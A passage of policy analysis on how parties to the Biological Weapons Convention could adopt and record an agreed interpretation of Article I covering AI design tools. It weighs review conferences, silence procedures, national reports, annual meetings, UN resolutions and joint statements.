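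Before the conference adopts the text, the president could ask whether any party disagrees with the interpretation, not only whether any party objects to adoption. Delegations could then state for the record that they accept it as the meaning of Article I. These statements would provide evidence of agreement that consensus alone does not. A government with doubts might use the opportunity to reject the interpretation, but supporters would be better off learning that then than in a later dispute.

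In December 2025, at Canada's suggestion, the Working Group's chair stopped accepting amendments that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto", he told delegates. That practice may be sensible for a paragraph on databases, but it would be unsuitable for an interpretation of Article I. A subsequent agreement needs the agreement of every party, so negotiators should not pass over even one government's objection to the proposed meaning.

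Some parties may be absent when a review conference adopts an understanding. Only 119 delegations attended the annual meeting in December 2025, although the Convention had 189 parties. After the conference, the three depositary governments could send the understanding to every party and ask any that disagreed to reply by a certain date. A party's silence after such a request would be much better evidence of acceptance than its silence about a sentence in a long declaration. Delegates are already negotiating a written silence procedure, under which a proposal to set up a temporary expert group would take effect unless someone objected.

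**National reports.** Governments' later conduct could confirm the agreement if they reported that conduct. By 9 December, 117 parties had submitted their annual confidence-building reports for 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row. The forms already cover legislation, and the Working Group's draft would have the 2027 conference begin reviewing the forms. A new question could cover what each government has done about AI design tools and which article of the Convention it was implementing. The answers would avoid a weakness in the evidence on synthetic DNA, where few national laws mention the Convention. They would still be incomplete, since 72 parties had not reported.

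### Whether another meeting could adopt it

Legally, all the parties could agree on an interpretation at any meeting or by exchanging letters. But they disagree about the powers of meetings other than review conferences, and an opponent could use that disagreement to challenge an interpretation adopted at one of them.

The annual meeting is the obvious alternative to a review conference. The 2022 review conference made it responsible for managing the programme between review conferences, including "budgetary, financial and organisational matters", but reserved decisions on further action for the next review conference. The mandate does not mention interpreting the convention. According to CBW Events, a core disagreement remains over whether annual meetings may take substantive decisions at all. Some delegations accept such decisions only from a review conference, while others think a review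 conference can delegate its powers.

The 2016 review conference set a precedent for delegation when it could not agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018–2020. But a programme of work is an organisational matter. Supporters of wider powers for the annual meeting can argue more persuasively that, since the same states attend both meetings, it is odd to trust their judgment only once every five years. Even so, a government that had always denied the annual meeting's power to decide such questions could say that it never meant to accept an interpretation there. The 2027 conference could prevent that argument by expressly asking a later annual meeting to settle the question.

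The Working Group can recommend an interpretation but not adopt one for the parties. Under its mandate, it reports to the next review conference, or to an earlier special conference if the parties call one. A special conference could adopt an understanding on AI with much the same authority as a review conference. A plan to hold one in 2025 collapsed in December 2024, when Russia disagreed with the plan's supporters about what the Working Group's mandate meant. There is now little reason to revive the plan because the review conference is due in 2027.

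The UN General Assembly could also support an understanding on AI, but it could not replace agreement among the Convention's parties. It adopts a resolution on the Convention each year, and the one of 1 December 2025 passed without a vote. But its membership differs from the Convention's. Israel is a UN member but has not joined the Convention, while the Holy See and the State of Palestine are parties to the Convention but not UN members. A paragraph on AI in the resolution would therefore show wide support without proving that every party agreed.

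Governments that do not want to wait for the review conference could issue a joint statement of how they read Article I. There is a precedent on a smaller question. After Russia's intervention in December 2024, 39 states, including the United States, Japan and most members of the European Union, submitted a paper giving their own interpretation of the Working Group's mandate. A similar paper on AI would count only under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, but it would put their reading on record before the conference, which would protect them if the conference then rejected an understanding.
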